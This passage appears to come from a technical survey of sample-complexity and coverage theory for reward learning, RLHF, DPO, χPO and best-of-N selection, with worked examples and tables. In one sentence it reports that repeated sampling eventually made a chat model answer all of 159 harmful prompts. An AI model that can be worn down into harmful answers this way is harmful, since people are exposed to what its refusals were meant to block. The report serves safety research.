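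The best N therefore depends on the number of comparisons. On synthetic data, larger N gave higher accuracy in small samples, but N = 2 matched or beat the larger values from 8,192 comparisons onwards and led N = 8 by up to 10 points at 131,072. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, using a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. Larger N never became worse on these real prompts, so the experiment supports the benefit of large margins more clearly than the harm of low connectivity.

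The model that generates the candidates also matters, because the margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates that score between them. For safety data, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, as the researchers had predicted, because it separated harmful responses from acceptable ones.

### Optimisation finds the rare error

A reward can order almost every pair correctly and still lead to bad responses. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) construct an example where the reward is wrong only on responses that hardly ever occur in training. Here is a version with 1,000 comparisons and the coding prompt.

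The reference policy writes a slow but working program 50% of the time, a broken one 49.9% of the time, and two unusual programs, U and V, 0.05% of the time each. The reward class contains two functions, which both give the slow program a reward of 0.5 and the broken one 0. One function gives U a reward of 1 and V a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. The first function is correct, because U is excellent and V crashes.

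The 1,000 comparisons contain 2,000 sampled programs. With probability 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%, neither U nor V is among them. The two reward functions then have the same log-loss, and the learner may return the wrong one. On fresh pairs from the reference policy, the wrong function can make a mistake only if U or V appears, which happens in 0.2% of pairs. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons would therefore be at least 99.8% on average. But V has the highest learned reward, so a policy that maximises this reward always produces a crash. That policy earns a true reward of 0, while the reference policy averages 0.25.

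Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally maximises the average learned reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward, and rescales the products to sum to one. With β = 0.05, this factor is about 22,000 for the slow program and 485 million for V. The policy then produces V 96% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.02.

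*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same weakness. It skips the reward model by solving the formula for r, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in comparisons, so DPO can fit the policy π to them directly with the log-loss. If the candidate policies correspond to the two reward functions, DPO learns the same policy as RLHF.

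### Coverage of one good policy

No method could learn from these data that U is excellent. But the data do show that the slow program is better than the broken one, so a good method should at least match a policy that always writes the slow program. Huang and colleagues call such a benchmark a *comparator policy*. Its *coverage coefficient* is

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the average, over responses from π, of how much more often π produces a response than the reference policy does. It is 2 for the policy that always writes the slow program and 2,000 for the one that always writes V.

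The coefficient determines how far a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let e be the error of the learned reward. Its average under π equals the average of (π/π_ref)·e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(C^π) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. In the example, the root-mean-square error is √0.001, or 0.032, so the bound is 0.045 for the slow program and 1.4 for V. The bound for V is uninformative when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the error then cannot exceed 1.

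A method that relies on the learned reward everywhere needs a small coverage coefficient C^π for every policy it might choose, whereas a guarantee under *single-policy coverage* needs one only for the comparator. Huang and colleagues obtain such a guarantee with a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which equals (C^π − 1)/2 and so penalises poor coverage directly. The KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of the probability ratio. For the policy that always writes V, the KL divergence is 7.6 and the χ²-divergence is about 1,000.

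Their algorithm, *χ²-preference optimisation* (χPO), makes a small change to DPO. Where DPO uses log u for the probability ratio u = π/π_ref, χPO uses u + log u, and it clips very large reward differences. For a reward of at most R_max, this limits the ratio to 1 + R_max/β, up to a constant, whereas DPO allows e^(R_max/β). In the example with β = 0.05 and the same wrong reward function, the resulting policy writes the slow program 99.4% of the time and V 0.5% of the time, and its true reward is 0.497.

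A stronger KL penalty also helps here. With β = 0.15, the DPO policy has a true reward of about 0.47. But a strong penalty keeps the policy from exploiting small reward differences that the data do establish. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt with such a difference. They prove that for every β, with constant probability, DPO falls short of the comparator by at least a constant over log n, where n is the number of comparisons. χPO falls short by at most order 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves the lower bound for DPO and divides the upper bound for χPO by about 32.

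In general, if the policy class Π is finite and contains the best policy under the combined penalty, then with a suitable β the shortfall of χPO is at most of order

V e^(2R_max) √(C^π log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V bounds the reward differences that the policies imply. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which a developer may not know. A β that needs no such knowledge gives C^π in place of √(C^π). The exponential factor has the same origin as the constant c in the connectivity bound, and it is above 22,000 for R_max = 5. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may form cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone. Hanneke, Wang and Xu's condition that good candidates have at least a fixed probability likewise rules out good responses that almost never occur.

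Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a common setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. Poor settings therefore hurt χPO less than DPO, but the two methods performed about equally well at their best settings.

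### Reward dimension and policy dimension

Learning a reward first and optimising a policy directly also differ in how many parameters the comparisons must determine. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for a linear reward with d_R features and a *loglinear* policy with d_P features, in which a response's log-probability is linear in its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Assuming Bradley–Terry labels and perfect optimisation, the paper derives upper and lower bounds that match in their dependence on d_R and d_P.

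| | Error from n comparisons | Price of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, then RLHF | √(d_R/n) | β × KL divergence of the best policy from the reference |
| DPO | d_P/(βn) | the same |

RLHF can make β very small to remove the error that the penalty adds, but DPO cannot, because β also appears in the denominator of its error. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), and its total error is then of the same order. The comparison between the methods therefore depends on the dimensions of the reward and policy classes. With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the errors are about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants and coverage factors.

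We might expect d_P to be the larger of the two. The best policy's log-probabilities are those of the reference policy plus r/β, so the policy features have to describe both the reward and the reference policy's log-probabilities. If the same features can describe both, RLHF loses its advantage.

DPO can do better than RLHF when the linear reward class does not contain the true reward. If the closest linear reward differs from the true one by ε_app, RLHF keeps an error of order ε_app however many comparisons it gets. According to Nika and colleagues, the corresponding term for DPO is proportional to β, so it shrinks as n grows and β falls. This advantage requires a policy class that can represent good policies even though the reward class cannot represent the reward. All these bounds concern linear models with fixed features, so they don't establish which method is better for a network that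 learns its features.

### Whether anyone can compute the bounds

A developer cannot find out whether 50,000 comparisons are enough by plugging numbers into most of these formulas. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing bounds depend on either the complexity of the reward class, which is often unknown for a network, or the true parameters, which the learner is trying to find. Some earlier bounds for nonlinear rewards also contain a constant term that remains even with infinite data.

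Chen and colleagues instead bound the distance between the learned and the true parameters. For d parameters, the bound shrinks like √(d log(d/δ)/n). Each training pair gives a gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the learned parameters, and the bound's constant depends on α̂, the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of these gradients. For linear rewards the gradient is z, so α̂ measures the same thing as connectivity. A developer can compute α̂ from the data and the learned parameters.

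The theorem requires α̂ to be above zero, which rules out most large reward models. Each comparison contributes one gradient, and n gradients span at most n directions, so if a network has more parameters than there are comparisons, α̂ is zero and the bound is vacuous. With 10,000 comparisons, a linear reward on 4,096 frozen features could satisfy the condition, but a model with billions of trainable parameters could not. The theorem also assumes that the true reward lies in the class and that the network's derivatives are bounded. For nonlinear rewards, it holds only above an unspecified sample size.

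The quantity α̂ may be more useful for choosing data than for certifying a model. Chen and colleagues trained a reward with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons for a simulated running robot, then added 50 trajectories. Adding random trajectories raised its accuracy from 73% to 77%, while adding trajectories chosen to maximize α̂ raised it to 96%.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, instead bound the performance of the final policy, using a *PAC-Bayes* bound that avoids measuring the complexity of the whole class. One fixes a prior distribution P over policies before seeing the evaluation data, and may choose any distribution Q after seeing it. The penalty for this choice is the KL divergence of Q from P. For a developer who picks one of M saved checkpoints, the penalty is at most log M, even if each checkpoint has billions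 of parameters.

The bound limits the gap between the score that a developer measures, using the learned reward and a clipped KL penalty, and the policy's true score. It has three parts:

- The sampling error comes from evaluating on finitely many prompts and responses.
- The reward-shift error is the coverage factor from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution.
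- The clipping error arises because developers cap extreme probability ratios when they estimate the KL penalty.

With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.05, log-ratios clipped at 10, and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.044 for a single policy fixed in advance and 0.066 for the best of 100 checkpoints. For a fixed total number of responses, the bound is tighter with more prompts and fewer responses per prompt. Samples from the policy also give an estimate of the clipping error.

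The reward-shift error still cannot be estimated from the preference data, because it depends on the difference between the learned and the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge preference labels typically do not reveal directly. In the example with programs U and V, this error is the only part that would reflect the crash, and the data contain no information about it. A developer could estimate it by obtaining true scores for a sample of responses. But a developer who can obtain true scores could also score the final policy's own responses and measure its performance directly, without a coverage factor.

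## Choosing a good response from labelled samples

A learner with true scores for sampled responses can answer a new prompt by sampling several responses from the reference policy and picking one, so it doesn't need to move away from that policy. In August 2026 Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved which binary reward classes allow a learner to pick good responses this way after finitely many labelled samples. Their theorem assumes nothing about features or the size of the class.

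### The setting and the γ condition

Each of the m training examples consists of a prompt x, drawn from an unknown distribution D, and a labelled slate of k responses that the reference policy π_ref generates independently for x. At test time, the learner gets a new prompt and k new unlabelled responses, and it succeeds if it picks a good one. It can sample from π_ref but has no access to the policy's probabilities.

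A learner can pick a good response only if the slate contains one, so Hanneke, Wang and Xu assume that π_ref produces a good response with probability at least γ on every prompt outside a set of probability zero. All k responses are then bad with probability at most (1 − γ)^k ≤ e^(−γk), which is at most ε once k reaches ln(1/ε)/γ. If the policy writes a working program a quarter of the time, a slate of 12 contains no working program at most 3.2% of the time.

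A single γ for almost every prompt is a strong assumption. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially in k. But when averaged over 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate of a family of small language models shrank only like a power of k. A power law k^(−b) arises when the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), so whatever positive γ one chooses, some problems have success rates below it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception in repeated attempts to make chat models answer 159 harmful prompts. One model answered all of them within the sampling budget, and its failure rate fell faster than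 any power law.

The proof of the theorem uses γ only to limit how often a slate contains no good response, so a limit on the average failure rate would also work, but the slates may have to be much larger. If success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so reducing it to 5% takes 19 responses and reducing it to 0.5% takes 199. With γ = 1/4, 11 responses are enough for 5% and 19 for 0.5%.

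### Learnability and the alignment dimension

The definition of learnability adds one number, the slate size, to the PAC definition. A reward class R is *alignment learnable* if some learning algorithm meets the following guarantee for every γ, ε and δ between 0 and 1. There is a finite slate size k₀, and for every k ≥ k₀ there is a finite number of training slates m₀. If the algorithm trains on m ≥ m₀ slates of size k, then with probability at least 1 − δ over those slates, it picks a good response to a fresh prompt with probability at least 1 − ε. The same k₀ and m₀ must work for every true reward in R, every prompt distribution and every reference policy that meets the γ condition.

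The *alignment dimension* of a reward class R determines whether R is learnable. It is defined using triples (x₁, y₁, y₁′), …, (x_d, y_d, y_d′), each made of a prompt and two responses to it. R *alignment-shatters* these d triples if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function in R gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to the other response in each pair. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which R alignment-shatters some set of d triples, or infinity if there is no largest d. Several triples may share a prompt.

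**Theorem** (Hanneke, Wang and Xu). A binary reward class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

Suppose a developer knows that exactly one of two function names works in each of ten programming languages, but not which one. If the answers are independent, there are 2^10 possible reward functions and the alignment dimension is 10. If the first name works either in all ten languages or in none, the dimension is 1, because learning the answer for one language also gives the answer for the other nine.

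Shattering d triples takes 2^d different reward functions, so a finite class has alignment dimension at most log₂|R|. For a transformer with N 32-bit weights, this bound is at most 32N. Infinite classes can also have a small alignment dimension, even when their VC dimension is infinite.

### Comparators that are undefined on ties

The proof that a finite dimension is enough starts by turning each reward function r into a comparator g_r. The value g_r(x, y, y′) is 0 if only y is good, 1 if only y′ is good, and undefined if the two rewards are equal. A set of triples is alignment-shattered exactly when these comparators realise every pattern of 0s and 1s on it. The alignment dimension of R is therefore the VC dimension of its comparators, not counting patterns with an undefined value.

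*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) develops the PAC theory of *partial concepts*, which are functions that may be undefined on some inputs. It assumes that the data come only from inputs on which the target is defined. One motivation was classification with a margin, where a classifier can be left undefined near its boundary. The paper proves that a partial class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as in the classical theory.

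Empirical risk minimisation, however, no longer works in general. Suppose there are n inputs, with n large and even, and each function in the class returns 0 on half of them and is undefined on the other half. No input has label 1, so the VC dimension is 0, and a predictor that always returns 0 makes no mistakes. But a learner that must return a member of the class has to guess which half the target is defined on. With fewer than n/4 examples, it is likely to guess wrong on a constant fraction of that half.

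Filling in the undefined values does not repair this in general. Alon and colleagues construct a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every way of filling in the values gives a class of infinite VC dimension.

The same obstacle affects reward classes, because any partial class can be converted into a reward class. Each input has two responses. Only the first is good where the partial concept is 0, only the second is good where it is 1, and both are good where it is undefined. The alignment dimension of this reward class equals the VC dimension of the partial class. Some reward classes of alignment dimension 1 therefore have comparators that cannot be completed to a class of finite VC dimension, and the earlier bounds for noiseless comparators do not apply to them.

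### The one-inclusion graph

Alon and colleagues instead use a predictor that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth invented for ordinary binary classes. Given n − 1 labelled inputs and one test input, the learner lists every pattern of 0s and 1s that the class realises on all n inputs, leaving out patterns with an undefined value. These patterns are the vertices of the *one-inclusion graph*, and an edge joins any two patterns that differ on exactly one input.

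The n − 1 known labels leave either one possible pattern, which determines the prediction, or two patterns joined by an edge. To choose between two, the learner first gives every edge a direction without using the labels, then predicts the missing label from the pattern the edge points to.

For example, three running times in increasing order are labelled 1 below an unknown cutoff and 0 above it. The possible patterns are 000, 100, 110 and 111, which form a path. Suppose every edge points towards 111 and the true pattern is 110. If the first label is hidden, only 110 fits the other two, so the prediction is correct. If the second is hidden, 100 and 110 both fit, and the edge points to 110, so the prediction is again correct. If the third is hidden, 110 and 111 both fit, and the edge points to 111, so the prediction is wrong.

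A hidden label leads to a mistake exactly when its edge points away from the true pattern. If we hide each label in turn, the number of mistakes is therefore the number of edges that leave the true pattern. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that if the VC dimension is d, one can direct the edges so that at most d of them leave each pattern. Since all n inputs come independently from the same distribution, the test input is equally likely to be any of them. The average probability of a mistake is therefore at most d/n.

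The argument also holds for partial classes because it concerns only the n inputs. On those inputs, the fully defined patterns form an ordinary binary class of VC dimension at most d. The learner does not need to extend a comparator to all pairs of responses.

The bound d/n is an average over training samples, and the error on an individual sample can be much larger. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, showed that for many classes, including halfspaces with two or more features, some valid choice of directions gives an error of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. At δ = 0.01, that is a hundred times the average, up to constants. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a procedure from Alon and colleagues that trains many such predictors, each on a small part of the data, and takes a majority vote that fits every training label.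 A few training examples determine the whole vote, which limits overfitting. The procedure multiplies the number of examples needed for error η by a factor of log²(d/η).

*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) shows that the extra factor can be avoided. It combines predictors trained on longer and longer initial segments of the data, and the combination has error at most 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound holds for partial as well as ordinary classes.

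### The tournament

The learner can use pairwise comparisons to choose among k responses. In training, it picks two responses at random from each slate and discards the pair if both are good or both are bad. It fits a comparator to the remaining pairs. At test time, it compares every pair of candidates in the slate, gives the winner of each comparison one point, and returns a candidate with the most points, breaking ties at random.

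**Lemma.** Suppose a slate contains at least one good response and the comparator is right about every pair with one good and one bad response. Then every response with the most points is good.

To prove this, let the slate contain G good and B bad responses. Each good response beats all B bad ones, so it has at least B points. Each bad response loses to every good one and can beat at most the other B − 1 bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 points.

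In a slate with the working programs A and C and two copies of the broken program D, A and C each get at least two points and each copy of D gets at most one. This holds whatever the comparator's answers are for A against C, or for one copy of D against the other. In a larger slate, the answers between equally good responses can even form cycles without letting a broken program outscore a working one.

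The learner can go wrong in two ways, and the proof allows each a probability of ε/2. The slate may contain no good response, which has probability at most ε/2 if k ≥ ln(2/ε)/γ. Or the comparator may get some mixed pair wrong. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs in a slate, so it is enough that a random pair is both mixed and wrongly ordered with probability at most

η = ε/(k(k − 1)).

For γ = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, the first condition gives k ≥ 4 ln 20 = 11.98, so k = 12. A slate of 12 has 66 pairs, so η = 0.05/66 ≈ 0.00076. To pick a good response 90% of the time, the comparator has to be right on more than 99.9% of random pairs, counting ties as right.

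Discarding ties does not increase the order of the error over random pairs. If a fraction μ of pairs is mixed, about μm of the m training pairs remain, and the comparator's error on mixed pairs is of order d/(μm). A random pair is mixed with probability μ, so the probability that it is mixed and the comparator orders it wrongly is of order d/m, whatever μ is.

### How many slates are enough

Putting these steps together, Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that the tournament succeeds if m is at least a constant times

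(k²/ε)(d log²(dk/ε) + log(1/δ)),

with d replaced by 1 if it is zero. Up to logarithms, this is k²d/ε for fixed δ. With k at its smallest permitted value, it is of order d/(γ²ε), so halving the share of good responses roughly quadruples the number of slates.

The constant in this bound is unspecified, but Aden-Ali and colleagues have a sharper result for partial classes with an explicit constant. Using that result in the same proof removes the squared logarithm and gives the following figures for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

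| γ | Slate size k | Pairs per slate | Permitted error η | Sufficient number of slates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 92,000 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 66 | 0.00076 | 407,000 |
| 1/10 | 30 | 435 | 0.00011 | 2.7 million |
| 1/100 | 300 | 44,850 | 0.0000011 | 277 million |

These worst-case guarantees hold even if the comparator's mistakes all fall on different slates and each one makes the learner pick a bad response. In practice, mistakes may cluster on a few difficult prompts, and a good response can lose one comparison and still win the tournament.

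The training procedure uses only two responses per slate, so the guarantee still holds if developers label just two responses to each training prompt, or if they only report which one is better or that the two are tied. The slate needs k candidates only at test time. A learner that receives more candidates than the γ condition requires can ignore the extra ones, so the number of training slates does not grow with k.

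Computing the predictions can be hard because a one-inclusion graph on n inputs can have up to (en/d)^d vertices, which is around 10^50 for d = 10 and n = 407,000. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids listing them. It learns any partial class of finite VC dimension by repeatedly querying an oracle that decides whether some member of the class fits a given set of labelled examples. For reward classes, the oracle decides whether some reward function in R orders a list of pairs in a given way. The number of queries is polynomial, but the number of examples grows like d³ instead of d. Answering even one query may be hard when the reward functions are neural networks.

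### Why an infinite dimension prevents learning

For the other half of the theorem, Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that if the class alignment-shatters d > 4mk² triples, every learner fails on some problem. In their construction, a hidden random bit for each pair determines which of its two responses is good.

Two shattered pairs with the same prompt can't share a response, because some choice of bits would then make that response both good and bad. The bits can therefore all be independent. The prompt distribution gives each prompt a probability proportional to its number of pairs, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among the responses in that prompt's pairs. Exactly one response in each pair is good, so the γ condition holds with γ = 1/2.

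The mk labelled responses in the training data reveal at most mk of the d bits. Each of the k responses in a test slate belongs to a revealed pair with probability at most mk/d, so the probability that any of them does is at most mk²/d, which is below 1/4. With probability at least 3/4, therefore, the learner has no information about any candidate, and whichever one it picks is bad with probability 1/2. The expected error is then at least 3/8, so for some fixed choice of the bits, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7.

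If the alignment dimension is infinite, one can choose d above 4mk² for any m and k, so no finite amount of data is enough. More candidates at test time don't help, because their hidden bits are also unknown.

The two bounds are far apart. For k = 12 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is of order 1,440d, before constants and logarithms, while the lower bound rules out learning only when m is below d/576. Part of the gap arises because one slate can reveal k bits when shattered pairs share a prompt. If all the shattered pairs have different prompts, a slate reveals only one bit, and the same argument shows that learning fails whenever d > 4m. The usual refinement from binary classification, which puts most of the probability on one prompt and a share of order ε on the rest, would raise that lower bound to order d/ε. The upper bound would then be larger by a factor of k², up to logarithmic factors.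 Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave the best dependence on γ, ε and δ as an open problem.

### Affine halfspace rewards

Affine halfspaces illustrate how the alignment dimension differs from the VC dimension. In this class, a response is good when w·φ(x, y) + c > 0, where φ gives n features and the learner knows neither the weights w nor the intercept c. The class has VC dimension n + 1 when the features can take any values. For instance, it shatters the set containing the zero vector and the n vectors with a 1 in one feature and zeros elsewhere.

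If y is good and y′ is bad, then w·φ(x, y) + c > 0 ≥ w·φ(x, y′) + c. Subtracting cancels the intercept and leaves w·z > 0, where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). If the class alignment-shattered d triples, halfspaces through the origin would shatter the d differences z. These halfspaces have VC dimension n, so the alignment dimension is at most n. It equals n if, for each feature, some pair of responses has values 1 and −1 on that feature and 0 on all others. With c = 0, the sign of each weight then determines which response in the corresponding pair is good.

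With one feature, the class contains every cutoff, with the good responses either above or below it. A binary classifier has to learn where the cutoff lies and which side is good. A selector only has to learn which side is good, and it can infer that from a single mixed pair (one good response and one bad). It then picks the candidate with the highest or lowest value accordingly.

With many features, the difference between n + 1 and n hardly affects the number of examples needed. The class is easier to learn than the general theorem suggests because the rule "prefer y if w·z > 0" assigns labels to ties without raising the VC dimension above n, so a support vector machine can replace the one-inclusion graph. Apart from exact ties, the tournament then returns the candidate with the highest w·φ, so the learner can compute k scores and skip the comparisons.

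### A wrong class and a fixed slate

The theorem assumes that the true reward lies in R and that every label is correct. Alon and colleagues proved that partial classes of finite VC dimension are also learnable in the agnostic setting, but this doesn't give a useful guarantee for the tournament. If the best comparator in the class gets 1% of random pairs wrong, adding up the errors over the 66 pairs in a slate of 12 only bounds the failure rate at 66%.

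The learner can also select only from the slate, which sometimes makes its task harder than producing a response. In the earlier class, response 1 is always good and exactly one of responses 2 and 3 is good, so a learner that writes its own answer can always give response 1 and needs no data. But the reference policy may generate only responses 2 and 3. The class alignment-shatters these pairs on any number of prompts, so its alignment dimension is infinite and no selector can learn it. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues study learners that produce their own response, and different dimensions characterize which classes those learners can learn. Hanneke, Wang and Xu defend selection by arguing that developers usually want to stay close to the reference policy, to keep its fluency and broad knowledge.

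### One label per prompt

What a learner can do with only one labelled response per training prompt is less clear. Hanneke, Wang and Xu conjecture that the alignment dimension might also determine learnability in this case if the learner still has several candidates at test time.

The following example shows that the conjecture needs a further condition if the learner sees nothing but the labelled responses. There are three responses, and response 3 is always good. In one half of the reward class, response 1 is good whenever response 2 is. In the other half, response 2 is good whenever response 1 is. The rewards otherwise vary freely from prompt to prompt. The alignment dimension is 1, and two labels on one prompt can reveal which half contains the true reward. Suppose it is the first half, with three kinds of prompt:

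| Share of prompts | Good responses | What the reference policy generates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2, equally often |
| 40% | 3 only | 1 and 3, equally often |
| 20% | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 only |

A single labelled response is then "1, good", "1, bad", "2, good", "2, bad" or "3, good", each with probability 20%. Swapping responses 1 and 2 throughout the table gives a reward from the other half of the class without changing these probabilities. If there are so many prompts that they almost never repeat, and their kinds are assigned at random, the learner cannot distinguish the two cases from any number of single labels. It can only guess on the almost 40% of test slates that contain both 1 and 2 but not 3, so its error is close to 20% on average over the two cases. The γ condition holds throughout with γ = 1/2.

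This example doesn't settle the question for a learner that can also draw unlabelled responses to the training prompts. On the prompts where response 1 is bad, such a learner would see the policy generate response 3 before the swap and response 2 after it.

### Real-valued preferences

Hanneke, Wang and Xu also propose a version for real-valued rewards but do not solve it. Each training example would be a prompt, two responses from the reference policy, and a label marking the one with the higher true reward. For a new prompt, the learner would have to give a response that beats a fresh sample from the reference policy with probability at least 1 − ε. They think the main difficulty is measuring the quality of the reference policy, since a "good response" no longer has a fixed meaning. They also ask whether a condition in terms of γ, ε and δ alone could replace coverage of a better comparator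 policy, which existing theories use.

If ties have probability zero and the learner can sample candidates at test time, the tournament gives a partial answer. The best of N independent samples beats a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. This holds for every reference policy without ties, so no γ condition is needed. If the comparator orders every pair of candidates correctly, the best candidate wins, and N of order 2/ε is enough. A comparator class with finite VC dimension d is therefore sufficient, and learning takes at most on the order of d/ε³ noiseless comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Finite VC dimension may not be necessary, however, and the result doesn't cover annotators who make mistakes on close pairs.

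## Three reward classes that defeat standard methods

The tournament needs a comparator and a way to train it without filling in ties, so a simpler method would be more convenient. Hanneke, Wang and Xu rule out natural candidates by constructing three reward classes, on each of which a standard method fails. All three classes are learnable because they have alignment dimension 0 or 1.

The failures all occur on prompts missing from the training data. With 100,000 equally likely prompts and 1,000 training slates, these prompts make up at least 99% of test prompts.

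### Best-of-N selection

*Best-of-N* draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each with a learned reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that only the order of the scores matters. A binary reward gives every response it accepts the same score, so if it accepts several candidates, or none, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is returned.

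Theories of best-of-N usually take the learned reward as given. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a bound on the learned reward's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. It proves that performance can still get worse when N is large, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad response that the learned reward overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports this effect in a small language model on school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Hanneke, Wang and Xu instead ask whether training can produce a usable reward at all.

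### One response that is always good

In the first class, each prompt has two possible responses. Response 1 is good on every prompt, like a call to a library function that always works. Response 2 can be good on some prompts and bad on others, in any pattern, like hand-written code that only works for some prompts. The table shows a possible true reward function and one that a learner might return after training on prompts 1 and 2.

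| | Prompt 1 (training) | Prompt 2 (training) | Prompt 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1, true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 2, true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 1, learned reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 2, learned reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The VC dimension is infinite for the same reason as in the earlier three-response example. The alignment dimension is 0, because no function in the class makes response 2 good and response 1 bad. A selector needs no training data because it can return response 1 if the slate contains it and response 2 otherwise. This choice is wrong only if the whole slate is bad.

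ERM may nevertheless return the learned reward in the table, which fits every training label and accepts response 2 on every new prompt. Best-of-N then has to break a tie on every new prompt. Suppose the reference policy generates the two responses equally often. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it is wrong half the time, no better than a single sample from the reference policy. If it breaks ties in favor of response 2, it is wrong whenever the slate contains that response, which happens 98.4% of the time for N = 6. Treating the slate's whole set of good responses as a single label doesn't help, because the learner would still have to predict the arbitrary rewards of response 2.

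Worst-case ERM fails on this example, but some ERM learners succeed. One fits the training labels and rejects response 2 on every new prompt. Best-of-N then returns response 1 whenever it is among the N samples. The original ERM learner would also succeed if ties went to response 1.

A similar gap between ERM learners exists in classical learning with more than two labels. In binary classification, the sample sizes that different ERM learners need differ by at most a factor of order ln(1/ε). *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives a class with infinitely many labels where one ERM learner succeeds and another fails at every sample size. Each function in the class has a set A of inputs, and it returns the name of A on inputs in A and a star on all others. Suppose the true function's A is empty, so every label is a star. A bad ERM learner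 may return the function whose A contains every input outside the sample, which fits the data but is wrong on every new input. A good one returns the function with empty A unless a label in the sample names another set, and needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 93 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

### Good up to an unknown cutoff

A better choice of ERM learner does not rescue binary rewards in the second class. Each prompt has 2p + 1 possible responses in a fixed order, and the responses up to some cutoff s are good. For instance, response j could be a summary with j sentences, which is good if it fits within a limit that the prompt's author has in mind. The limit varies freely from prompt to prompt. Here is an example with p = 2:

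| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 sentences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 sentences | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 sentences | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference policy generates | 2 or 3 sentences | 4 or 5 sentences | 1 or 2 sentences |

The VC dimension is again infinite, since two-sentence summaries can be good or bad in any pattern across prompts. The alignment dimension is 0, because a longer summary is never good when a shorter one is bad. Choosing the shortest candidate therefore requires no training and succeeds whenever the slate contains a good response.

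*Learn-then-optimise* methods fit a reward function, possibly outside the class, to the training data and then apply best-of-N to it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a binary reward to defeat every such method. They draw each prompt's cutoff s uniformly from 1 to 2p. The reference policy generates responses s and s + 1, each half the time, so one is good and the other is bad.

On a new prompt, the learned reward assigns values a₁, …, a_{2p+1}, each 0 or 1, without any information about s. If a slate contains both responses, best-of-N picks the good one when a_s = 1 and a_{s+1} = 0, and the bad one when the values are reversed. When they are equal it has to break a tie. With random tie-breaking, its average chance of success is therefore (1 + a_s − a_{s+1})/2. Averaging over s cancels all the values except the first and the last, which leaves

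1/2 + (a₁ − a_{2p+1})/(4p) ≤ 1/2 + 1/(4p).

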